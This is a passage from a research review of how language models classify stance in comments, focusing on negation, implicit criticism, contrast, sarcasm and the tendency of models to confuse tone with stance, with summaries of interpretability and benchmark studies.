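A generative model's last step resembles the embedding method. It also multiplies two lists of numbers and adds up the products, which gives the score wᵢ · h that determines the next token. But an embedding model computes the comment's list before any label enters the calculation, so it has to use the same list for every comparison. A generative model computes h from the comment, the codebook and the instructions together, so a "not" in the comment can lower one label's score without changing the others.

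The NevIR results support this, since the best prompted models did far better than any model that embeds the two texts separately. But joint reading makes the distinction possible without guaranteeing it. Llama-3.1, with about 7 billion parameters, scored 29.7 per cent, close to guessing and below the best embedding model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that generative models do react to "not", but they answer negated prompts correctly much less often than positive ones.

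Some projects could also reintroduce the weakness of embeddings. If the codebook is very long, a developer might use embeddings to pick the twenty nearest labels and show the generative model only those. Embeddings tend to place opposites close together, so the positive and negative labels for a topic would probably both make the list. The danger is greater if embeddings choose the worked examples in the prompt, because the closest match to a complaint could be a comment of praise.

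Similar labels are hard to separate even without embeddings. In *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), language models sorted questions that medical students had asked a simulated patient into twelve fixed codes. These included "routine background question" and "pathophysiologic reasoning question", which tests an idea about the cause of the illness. GPT-4o agreed well with the human experts on routine questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, but reached only 0.15 on reasoning questions. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on labelled examples, reached 0.90 and 0.56.

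To find out why, the researchers embedded 50 questions for each code and compared the codes. The average cosine similarity between codes was 0.857. Reasoning questions were closest to questions about symptoms, confirmations of what the patient had told the student, and follow-ups to diagnostic information. The models confused reasoning questions with all three, which fits the idea that models confuse neighbouring codes.

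The fit is only partial. The models most often mistook reasoning questions for routine questions, diagnostic questions in a logical order, or questions about symptoms. Routine questions were not among the nearest neighbours, but they made up 54 per cent of the data. The average of 0.857 is also hard to interpret on its own, because some embedding models give almost any pair of texts a high value. In Cao's tests, one family of models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 even to sentences that people rated as unrelated.

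A second codebook in the same study sorted students' questions partly by their purpose, such as filling a gap in knowledge or coordinating with others. The embeddings of these codes were far apart, but agreement was still only moderate to substantial, with kappas of 0.51 to 0.73 for gaps in knowledge and 0.39 to 0.59 for coordination. Similarity between codes therefore cannot explain all the errors. The researchers suspect that the models also struggle to apply definitions from a theory, and Mishra and colleagues' results with shuffled codebooks suggest the same.

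None of these codes were opposites, so the study did not directly measure stance reversal. But in the Texas pilot, Claude Opus 4 mixed up two codes with the same topic, one for a good attitude to the schools and one for a bad attitude to them.

### When the topic itself counts as negative

A topic can also push a model towards a judgement. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied harmless online comments that models had labelled toxic. Insults and swear words explain many of these false alarms. With a yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o flagged about half of the harmless comments that contained an offensive word and 7 per cent of those without one. Because comments without offensive words were far more common, they still accounted for about 42 per cent of the false alarms.

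To study that group, the researchers took short comments that a model had wrongly flagged and asked the same model to imagine who wrote each one and in what situation. They then used embeddings to check whether a topic, such as politics, was closer to the original comment or to the imagined scene. For each topic, they subtracted the share of comments where the topic was closer to the original from the share where it was closer to the scene. They repeated this with harmless comments that the model had correctly passed and compared the results.

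Politics, debate and conspiracy stood out in the scenes for wrongly flagged comments, while education was less prominent in those scenes than in the scenes for comments that passed. This pattern held for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-4 Turbo raised fewer false alarms than the other two, but its false alarms were more strongly associated with particular topics.

This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a political association moves a harmless comment towards "toxic", much as immigration vocabulary moved German TikTok comments towards "anti-immigrant". The model generated each scene in response to a separate prompt, so the scene may not reflect what drove the original judgement. People may also read the flagged comments as political. A direct test would change a comment's topic while keeping its wording and tone the same.

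## How language models process "not"

A generative model can react to a "not" because it reads the comment together with the codebook, but researchers have mostly studied this ability on a simpler task than classification. They insert "not" into a sentence or a question and check whether the model's output changes.

### Early tests with and without "not"

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested models on factual statements with a missing word, then on negated versions of the same statements. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and was slightly more confident in the negated version. In most of the test sets, the models ranked the possible words in almost the same order for both versions.

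In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", half of them negative. The model completed only about 20 per cent of new sentences correctly. After further training on labelled examples, it correctly classified every new sentence as true or false. The sentences were far simpler than real comments, but the result suggests that a model can fail at completing negated sentences and still learn to classify them.

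In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in larger models. They gave models sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___" and scored how often the top predictions were words the negation rules out, such as "painkiller", so 0 is the best score. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 0.083, GPT-3 with 175 billion scored 0.172, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 OpenAI trained to follow instructions, scored 0.195. The larger models therefore made this error more often.

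InstructGPT's training made it slightly worse than GPT-3 at completing negated sentences, but it was much better at textual entailment tests in which either sentence could contain "not". On one dataset with three possible answers, InstructGPT was right in 64 per cent of cases and GPT-3 in 27 per cent. On another with two possible answers, the figures were 77 and 53 per cent. In a small trial, ChatGPT handled many of the difficult examples, and the researchers cautioned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

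### Repeated answers in current models

Models still have the older weakness with completions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a reasonable answer to the second question, but models often answered "Madrid" again.

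The researchers built their pairs from six existing benchmarks. Two contain factual questions, two have reasoning questions about invented people with documents to consult, and two have questions about pictures. Each question had up to four negated versions, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning and negated the whole original. Of 126,756 pairs, 105,048 passed. Most of the rejected pairs used "never", which can add a meaning about time. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 pairs, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 91 per cent of decisions.

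Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on about half of the pairs. They counted only the questions that a model had first answered correctly, and measured how often its answer changed under negation. When an answer changed, they also checked whether the new one was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about a capital. The figures below are percentages averaged over the benchmarks. Llama and OLMo cannot process pictures, so their averages cover four benchmarks.

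| Model | Original question answered correctly | Answer changed under negation | Changed answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

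Even the best model repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases. When the models changed their answer, the new one was rarely nonsense and was usually still the kind of answer the question required. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, the opposite of what Truong and colleagues found for older models in 2023.

The test has two weaknesses. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and the checking model had instructions not to reject questions for being odd. A person asked it without warning might suspect a typo and answer "Madrid" too. Yoon and colleagues also do not say how much the two commercial models could reason before answering. That may matter, because the reasoning model o3-mini scored highest on NevIR, the test with nearly identical passages.

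When a question was negated, models were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been more confident in it. This may seem surprising, since someone certain that Madrid is the capital should find it easier to rule Madrid out. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions, and they were less likely to change their original answer when it was one of these favourites. This was true in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare.

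### From "not" to another answer

To explain these patterns, Yoon and colleagues examined what happens inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. A language model holds a list of numbers for each token and revises it in a sequence of layers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then transform each token's list separately. The final token's list in the last layer is h, which determines the scores of the possible next tokens.

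The researchers traced the influence of "not" by replacing parts of this computation with the matching parts from the paired question and measuring how far the model's preference moved from one answer to the other. Attention heads in layers 8 to 11 carried information from "not" to the words that state the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Heads in layers 22 to 25 then carried it to the final token. Very little information went directly from "not" to the final token.

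At the final token, the "not" had almost the same effect in every question. The researchers subtracted the list for each original question from the list for its negated version and averaged the differences:

d = average of [h(negated question) − h(original question)]

Here h is the final token's list in a middle layer. In layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine of 0.85 with d, so they pointed in similar directions whether the question was about a capital or the colour of a shirt. Yoon and colleagues call d the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the negated question's list, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases, so the signal has a causal effect in this model. The evidence is weaker for the other models. In the layers the researchers examined in detail, the same subtraction raised the share of original answers from 1 to 12 per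 cent in Qwen3.5-9B and made practically no difference in Llama 3.1 8B.

The signal triggers three changes in the later layers:

1. Some attention heads that had been reading "Spain" pay less attention to it, so the model retrieves "Madrid" less strongly.
2. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
3. A small set of neurons favours particular cities, such as Paris.

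To test the third change, the researchers reset 256 of the roughly 353,000 neurons in the later layers to the values they had for the original question. This moved the preference about a quarter of the way back to the original answer, while resetting random neurons had almost no effect. For each kind of answer, the model favoured similar candidates even when the original answers differed, so it tends to promote these candidates regardless of which answer it must exclude. This fits the finding that models often fail when the favoured candidate is also the answer to avoid.

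When the model repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are smaller. In one attention head in Gemma 3 12B, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 per cent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 per cent when it repeated the answer. The researchers then took 606 questions where the model had repeated its answer and doubled the change in the 256 neurons to strengthen the correction. This cut the share of repeated answers from 100 to 59 per cent.

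Confidence can make this kind of failure more likely, because a correction of fixed size can overturn a weak preference but not a strong one. Suppose, as an invented example, that "Madrid" has a score of 9 for the original question and "Paris" has 3. The "not" lowers Madrid's score by 4 and raises Paris's by 1, so Madrid still wins by 5 to 4. If Madrid had started at 6, the same correction would have left it at 2, and the model would have answered "Paris".

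This explanation is plausible, but Yoon and colleagues have not fully proved it. They tested whether the heads that read words like "Spain" support the original answer more strongly on questions where the models later fail. They did not find stronger support in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker. The extra confidence must therefore come from another part of the model, or the link between confidence and failure must have a different cause.

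### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. "Logit" is the technical name for a token's score. The method takes the change that "not" already causes in the scores and enlarges it:

target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score), with β at least 1

The researchers choose the smallest β at which another answer leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led on the original question. In the example, Madrid led Paris by 6 points, so β is 2.4. Madrid's target score is then 9 − 2.4 × 4 = −0.6 and Paris's is 3 + 2.4 × 1 = 5.4, which gives Paris a lead of 6. If Madrid had started at 6, its lead would have been 3 and β would have been 1.2. The more confident the original answer, the larger the correction the model has to learn. During training, the model learns to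 match these targets and is penalized for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from one of the two factual benchmarks and compared the result with three standard methods. The table shows the results on the other five benchmarks as percentages. Answer diversity measures how well the model avoids giving the same reply to most negated questions.

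| Training | Answer changed | Changed answer of the right kind | Answer diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive Logit Inversion Training | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Examples of other answers | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Penalty for the original answer | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Preference for another answer over the original | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

The penalty and preference methods changed more answers, but nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. The model trained on examples of other answers relied on a few stock replies. With the new method, the score on four general ability tests fell from 78.0 to 77.7, and the model answered the original questions as accurately as before.

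The new method did not solve the problem of favourite answers. When the favourite was also the original answer, the method raised the share of changed answers only from 34 to 40 per cent, while training on examples lowered it to 19 per cent. For the other questions, the new method reached 67 per cent. Both figures for the new method are well below the 85 per cent in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers trained only one model and did not test it on labelling text.

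### Two ways to represent "not a gas"

*How Language Models Process Negation* offers a second explanation of the failures. It compares two hypotheses about how models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". Under suppression, the model raises the scores of all animals, then lowers those of amphibians. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which directly raises the scores of suitable animals.

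Researchers wrote 648 pairs of prompts, one positive and one negated, and tested six open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. These were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each pair had two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model was right if it gave the correct one a higher score. The models were right on 92 to 97 per cent of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones. The "not" still moved the scores in the right direction in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, but often by too little to change which answer scored higher.

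The researchers examined how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process "not". In the early layers, attention heads move information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a simple statistical test on the numbers representing the phrase can detect almost perfectly whether "not" came before it. In the middle layers, around layer 14, other heads carry the result to the final token. When the researchers blocked these heads, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply.

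They then identified the words that the output of the middle layers would promote. These included "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In more than 80 per cent of the examples, a language model found promoted words related to the negated phrase. Suppressed words related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", appeared in more than 30 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models use both methods, with construction contributing more.

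If the models can represent "not a gas", something else must cause the wrong answers. The researchers traced them to attention heads in later layers, which make words associated with the concept more likely regardless of the "not". They switched these heads off by letting the final token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent in Mistral-7B. The researchers chose the best layer for this using the same prompts they measured the gain on, so the improvement on new prompts may be smaller.

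This pattern seems to form early in training. The researchers tested versions of OLMo 2, an open model, saved at different stages. The model reacted to "not" from an early stage, while its accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first and then partly recovered.

The two studies trace the errors to different parts of the model. Yoon and colleagues found that the correction itself is too weak or promotes the wrong answer, while *How Language Models Process Negation* attributes the errors to later heads that counteract a correction already made. Both can be true, because the final score is the sum of the support for the original answer and the effect of the "not", and the negation fails whenever the support is larger. The studies also differ in what they negate. "Not a gas" has a natural opposite that a model can represent, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves hundreds of possible cities.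 A comment that denies cooperation is more like "not a gas", since working alone is a natural opposite of working together.

A smaller study, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers often use because it is simple enough to examine in full. Using 12,000 pairs of matching positive and negated sentences written for the study, it found that a few attention heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6, have the strongest influence on how the model reacts to negation. Switching these heads off made the model less sensitive to negation in those sentences. In 360 pairs from a public dataset with more natural wording, it made the model slightly more sensitive, moving the average score from 0.762 to 0.755 (lower means more sensitive). A mechanism found in artificial sentences may therefore work differently in ordinary text.

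### "Not" in the question and "not" in the comment

In almost all of these experiments, the "not" is in the question or the sentence to complete, whereas in a negative comment it is in the text that the model has to label. For example, a university might ask a model "Did students in this course work together?" about the comment "We did not work together." The question contains no negation, and the correct answer is "no".

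Classifying the comment may be easier than answering the negated question about Spain, which requires the model to retrieve an answer, reject it and find another. The comment already contains the fact the model has to report, and the prompt contains the possible labels. The model also has no stored knowledge that these students worked together, so it has no confident answer to overcome.

However, stored knowledge cannot be the only cause of the failures. Two of the six benchmarks in Yoon and colleagues' study concern invented people, so the model has to find the answers in documents. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer under negation 67 per cent of the time on one of these benchmarks and only 35 per cent of the time on the other. In classification, the strong association between "work together" and the label Cooperation could have the same effect as the memorised "Madrid" has in a question.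 The "not" would then lower the label's score, but not enough to change the model's choice. No one has tested this directly.

The experiments with negated questions apply more directly to the instructions in a codebook, because an exclusion such as "do not use this label for complaints" is a negated instruction. The wording of a negation also matters. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models had very different accuracy on questions with the same meaning, depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expressed the negation.

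In several other studies, the negation is in the text itself. The best evidence about current models comes from hospitals, where software highlights alarming words such as "fracture" in radiology reports. If the report says "no fracture", the highlight is a false alarm, which closely resembles a stance reversal.

In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this distinction in 1,200 reports from three branches of a hospital. The models had to delete every finding that the radiologist ruled out or could not assess and leave the rest unchanged, and the researchers checked whether the right alert words had disappeared. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F-score of 97.4, Google's open model Gemma 4 reached 95.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus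 reached 95.0. Small models that the researchers trained on 4,200 labelled reports scored slightly higher, at 98.2 to 98.5.

Current models can thus recognise negation very reliably, at least under favourable conditions. Radiologists often use stock phrases such as "no evidence of", whereas students write things like "hardly anyone talked to each other". The prompt also told the models to look for negation and described its main forms, and a radiologist had refined it over many rounds with GPT-5.3 Chat. A typical prompt for sorting course comments doesn't include instructions about negation.

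Some errors remain with less formulaic text. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, GPT-5.2 assigned categories of symptoms and other features to 100 notes by neurologists. It made 83 assignments that the human reference did not contain. A second review found that 45 were probably correct. Negation errors, in which the model missed a denial in the note, were one of four causes of the other 38, so there cannot have been many of them.

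Older or smaller models do worse with negation. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* compared three systems on German emergency records. A zero-shot Mistral model was especially weak at recognising negated symptoms, while a BERT-type model trained on labelled records performed well throughout. Models differ similarly on negated statements in logical arguments. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that were right on more than 90 per cent of all arguments generally handled negated ones well too. GPT-4o was an exception, falling to chance or below on three types of argument when the prompt contained no examples.

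*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a direction in GPT-2 Small's internal representations that separates positive words from negative ones. When the surrounding text negated a sentiment word, the word's position along that direction flipped to the other side. This is some evidence that even a small, old model can represent "not good" differently from "good". But that internal difference does not guarantee a correct label, as the experiments with "not an amphibian" showed.

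### When negation makes praise look like criticism

A model can reverse a comment's stance by missing a "not" or by treating the "not" as a sign that the writer is unhappy. The second error can happen when students praise a course in negative words, such as "I have no complaints about my group" or "We never had a bad meeting."

*Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) studied words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "un-" or "-less", in tests of sentiment. Models were more accurate on the negative examples than on the positive ones, which suggests that they treated the prefix or suffix itself as a sign of negative sentiment. A model that does this could mistake a comment that calls a course "unforgettable" for criticism.

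The order of the statements also matters. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) tested two sentiment classifiers on sentences in which the writer revises an opinion. Both were highly accurate when the opinion changed from good to bad, but they struggled when it changed from bad to good, as in "I thought this film was bad, but it wasn't." The researchers suggest that film critics write the first kind of sentence more often, so the training data contains more of it. If so, training on examples of both kinds may help a classifier read course comments more accurately.

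These two studies concern sentiment and use older models than the radiology study. They suggest that an evaluation should include praise that contains a negation as well as complaints. Otherwise, a model that labels every comment containing "not" as negative would appear to handle negation perfectly.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies tests whether adding or removing a single "not" in a comment changes the stance label a current model assigns. The radiology study comes closest, but it tests whether a report affirms a finding, which is narrower than identifying a writer's position towards a target. The studies of the models' inner workings explain how a "not" affects the next word a model predicts, but they do not involve comments or codebooks.

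The forms of negation studied also differ from those in real comments. Yoon and colleagues used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". *How Language Models Process Negation* covers only explicit markers such as "not" and leaves words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody" to future work. No experiment described here traces how a model processes "hardly" or "a lack of", though both are natural ways to complain about group work.

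Models probably misread sentences with more than one negation more often than those with a single plain "not". The DeepSeek model that misread "not evidence of the failure of deterrence" had to combine "not" with "failure", which also reverses the meaning. A model must also combine two negations to understand a comment such as "I can't say that nobody helped", and a high score on "no fracture" gives little assurance that it will label that comment correctly.

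## Criticism that contains no negation

People often criticise something without using a negation, so a model could read every "not" correctly and still misread many complaints. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* gives some idea of how many. Models had to label sentences from online comments on eight disputed topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, agreed with the human labels on 78 per cent of the sentences. The researchers then examined the errors of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek model, and grouped many of them by the feature that seemed to cause the misreading.

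| Feature of the misread sentence | Errors (approximate) |
|---|---|
| A contrast, with a word such as "but" or "although" | 6,876 |
| A fact or statistic offered as evidence | 2,030 |
| Irony or an imagined situation | 1,392 |
| A chain of reasoning, with a word such as "because" | 1,291 |
| Implicit criticism | 813 |
| Emotional, informal language | 617 |
| Several negations | 154 |

The researchers give no figure for sentences with a single "not", so we can't tell from the table what share of all errors involves negation. The counts should also be read with care because "but" occurs in many sentences that models label correctly. In about 4,300 of the contrast errors, a model mistook a neutral sentence for an argument rather than reversing a stance. The human labels are also sometimes wrong. One person re-read 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the original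 labels, and sided with GPT-5.2 on 87 of them.

### Small amounts and plain facts

"We rarely met" contains no "not". To read it as a complaint, a reader has to compare how often the group met with how often it should have. The expected amount depends on the topic. "Participation was low" is a criticism, but "The workload was low" may be a compliment, so a model that always treats "low" as negative can misread the second.

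Search models handled this kind of implied negation worse than a plain "not" in the tests described earlier. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), small open models had to judge whether a text contained invented information, first with explicit negations only, then with some expressions such as "hardly", "fails to" and "doubt" added. Negation still lowered accuracy for most models and tasks, but the size of the drop varied by model, and Llama 2 improved on one task. The paper concludes that a test with "not" alone underestimates the weakness. The mixed results support only the weaker claim that such a test doesn't predict how a model will handle "hardly".

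A comment such as "Our group met twice in fourteen weeks" contains no word of judgement, so the reader has to supply the premise that two meetings are too few. *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) calls such statements implicit opinions. One of its examples is a laptop with "a long battery life", which is praise only because buyers want one. Readers can also disagree about the premise. For example, a fall in house prices pleases home buyers and worries sellers. A stance label should record the writer's view, and the writer may have been happy to meet only twice.

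The models in the argument study often missed arguments that relied on an unstated premise. One sentence reported research in which students at schools without uniforms had higher "self-perception scores" than students at schools with them. The human labellers took this as an argument against uniforms, but gpt-oss-120b classified it as neutral. That model made about 1,222 of the 2,030 errors on factual statements. GPT-5.2 rarely made such errors, but it was among the models most likely to mistake a neutral sentence for an argument.

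People also seem to infer more than models do. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with crowd workers. The workers accepted most of the models' inferences from a text but added many of their own, and the models were more cautious than the workers when the text was rich in social detail. Comments about who did the work in a group often contain such detail. A model that labels a complaint of this kind neutral misses the criticism but does not mistake it for praise.

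### Contrast and mixed comments

In "The tutor was kind, but our group fell apart after a week", the writer praises the tutor and criticises the group. The reader must work out which half is about the target and, if both are, which one expresses the writer's conclusion.

In English, the conclusion usually follows the "but". One commenter in the argument study said they strongly supported the second amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, but that something had to stop guns from reaching the wrong people. The human labellers took this as support for limiting access to guns. gpt-oss-120b gave more weight to the opening concession and labelled the sentence as containing no argument.

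Product reviews show the opposite problem. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested three models from early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 500 French reviews, half of them positive. The correct answer was the reviewer's own star rating, which is a better guide to the writer's view than a stranger's reading. Each model misread 2 of the 250 negative reviews and between 14 and 21 of the 250 positive ones. In 67 to 79 per cent of the misread positive reviews, the reviewer had used a word such as "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). These reviewers liked the product but mentioned a flaw, and the models gave the flaw too much weight.

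Telling a model to follow whatever comes after "but" would therefore help with the sentence about guns, but it could make the model less accurate on a review that says "I love it, but the strap is short." The prompt for the reviews also allowed only "positive" or "negative", so the models could not label a review as mixed.

The same researchers tested Japanese reviews, where writers often soften criticism by starting with a compliment, such as "The design is good, but". An entailment model mistook 39 of 250 negative reviews for positive ones. The three language models each classified 82 to 85 per cent of those 39 correctly, and missed only 6 to 8 of the full 250. The study is small, and the researchers sorted the errors themselves without a formal check, but the results suggest that politeness is no longer a serious obstacle for large models.

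Some mixed comments have no single correct label. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports that models agreed with human labels on 92.25 to 95.25 per cent of a set of film reviews, and that most of the disagreements were over reviews containing both praise and criticism. A person had labelled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, while GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1 labelled it negative on the grounds that "forgettable" outweighs the rest. Either label is defensible, and a university that needs to know what students liked would do better to record both the praise and the criticism.

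*Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using film reviews that contain several forms of criticism. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled 150,030 sentences and phrases as positive, negative or neutral. Each also had an average score from human raters, scaled from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The model and the raters chose opposite labels in 2,735 cases, just under 2 per cent. In 92 per cent of these cases, GPT-4o chose negative and the raters chose positive. Rajiv and colleagues found the same tendency in French.

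The researchers closely read 457 cases in which people and GPT-4o gave opposite ratings, and sorted them by cause. These were all the cases that people rated negative and GPT-4o positive, and a similar number that people rated strongly positive and GPT-4o negative. In 72 of the 457, the reviewer had combined words with opposite sentiment. For example, "You'll gasp appalled and laugh outraged" had a human score of 0.8, but GPT-4o called it negative.

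Two of the researchers also judged each case themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o in 71 per cent of the cases it had called positive, but in only 18 per cent of those it had called negative. Part of this gap comes from how the cases were selected. The positive human scores were all 0.8 or higher, which left little doubt, whereas the negative ones ran up to 0.4, the border with neutral. Still, when GPT-4o called a case negative that people had scored as strongly positive, it was usually wrong.

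### Wishes, suggestions and comparisons

A student who writes "I would have liked a group that answered my messages" describes a good group. The reader has to infer that the student didn't have one, because people rarely wish for what they already have. Similarly, "Next year, please make everyone contribute" implies that some students did not.

Film critics do something similar when they criticise a film by recommending a different one. One review begins, "Go rent 'Shakes The Clown', a much funnier film", and goes on to praise Robin Williams's performance in that film. The human raters recognised a bad review of the film in question and scored it 0.27, but GPT-4o called it positive, although the praise was for the other film. Of the 457 cases, 38 referred the reader to something else in this way, and in 34 of those people rated the text negative and GPT-4o rated it positive.

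Stance detection researchers have planned for such comments from the start. Mohammad and colleagues give the example of the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup", which should be labelled "against" when the target is Donald Trump. They told labellers that support for someone else can reveal opposition to the target, and that a tweet can reveal a stance even if it only gives information. GPT-4o had no comparable instruction for the film reviews. The researchers using it had asked it not to infer sentiment from context outside the text, which may have encouraged literal readings.

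Rhetorical questions also require the reader to fill in an answer. In the argument study, one commenter asked why schools should force students to wear uniforms they dislike. The expected answer is that they shouldn't, but gpt-oss-120b did not identify the question as an argument. None of these studies tested wishes or suggestions about a course, so it is unclear how often current models mistake them for praise.

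### Sarcasm

"Great teamwork, I only had to write all of it myself" opens with praise, then states a fact that contradicts it. The reader has to notice the contradiction and trust the fact. A model that relies on the words of praise labels this negative comment positive, whereas most mistakes on factual statements were neutral labels.

GPT-4o misread the film review "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" as positive, though people had scored it 0.09. But sarcasm and idioms accounted for only 30 of the 457 opposite readings, fewer than half as many as contradictory wording. GPT-4o gave the more positive reading in 15 of those 30, and people did in the rest. People also misjudge jokes. When one reviewer promised that the only pain at the end of the film would be hunger, the raters scored the comment slightly negative, while GPT-4o read it as a compliment, which was probably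 correct.

Haman tested three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3 on ContentBench, his benchmark of invented posts about research, half of which are sarcastic. Given the same prompt, the version with 4 billion parameters recognised 1 per cent of the sarcastic posts, the 12-billion version 53 per cent and the 27-billion version 97 per cent. A project that moves to a smaller model to save money can therefore lose nearly all of its ability to detect sarcasm, while its accuracy on plain praise and criticism hardly changes.

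Some sarcasm also depends on knowledge of the subject. In one of the posts, the writer is "genuinely thrilled" by a correlation that holds up in every analysis, as long as participant 12 stays in the sample. The reader has to know that a result which depends on one person is weak. Only 12 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm. With a course comment such as "Loved the group project, three whole days to write forty pages", the reader has to know how long such work takes.

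### Double negation

Two negative words can cancel, but often only partly. "It's not as if we never talked" implies that the group talked a little, perhaps less than it should have. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* notes that negating a negation does not always restore the original statement, and gives "Not bad!" as an understatement of "Good!". A label with only two values does not capture this difference of degree.

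Only 6 of the 457 cases among the film reviews involved double negation. One was "Never seems hopelessly juvenile", which had a human score of 0.41 and which GPT-4o called positive. GPT-4o's reading seems better, since the critic is saying that the film avoids a fault. We can't infer much about accuracy from six cases, and both this study and the argument study count errors but not the doubly negated sentences that the models read correctly.

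### Why tone is a poor guide to stance

In many of these errors, the model follows the emotional tone of the words and misses the writer's position. Song and colleagues give the example "The policy is harsh but necessary," in which "harsh" makes the tone negative but "necessary" shows that the writer supports the policy.

On controversial topics, a comment's tone often doesn't match its stance. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) analyses 6,324 Twitter replies that people labelled for both sentiment and stance, on topics including immigration and gender, along with older tweets labelled by Mohammad and colleagues. The tone was negative in 54 per cent of the replies that supported their target and 56 per cent of the older tweets that did. People often support a cause by attacking what threatens it. One tweet supported the target "Climate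 change is a real concern" by calling climate change the world's biggest terror threat. Opposition can also sound positive, as in "Life is our first and most basic human right", whose writer opposes legal abortion.

Based on these figures, a system that treated every negative tweet as opposition would misclassify more than half of the supporters as opponents. It would also count the tweet about the right to life as support for legal abortion. A prompt that asks for "sentiment" does not specify whether the model should report tone or position, so even a careful model could make the same errors.

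There is evidence that language models take this shortcut. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) grouped tweets by human sentiment labels and found that models tended to predict support for positive tweets and opposition for negative ones, even when the writer's stance was different. In most cases, the stronger this tendency was, the worse the model did at stance detection. The models it tested are now old.

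Models use tone as a shortcut for stance partly because it often works. *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025) found a strong correlation between sentiment and stance in two widely used datasets. In one, P-Stance, opponents mostly wrote in negative language and supporters in positive language. A model that reads only tone can score well on such data even if it misclassifies supporters who write in a negative tone.

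### Errors in PolitiSky24

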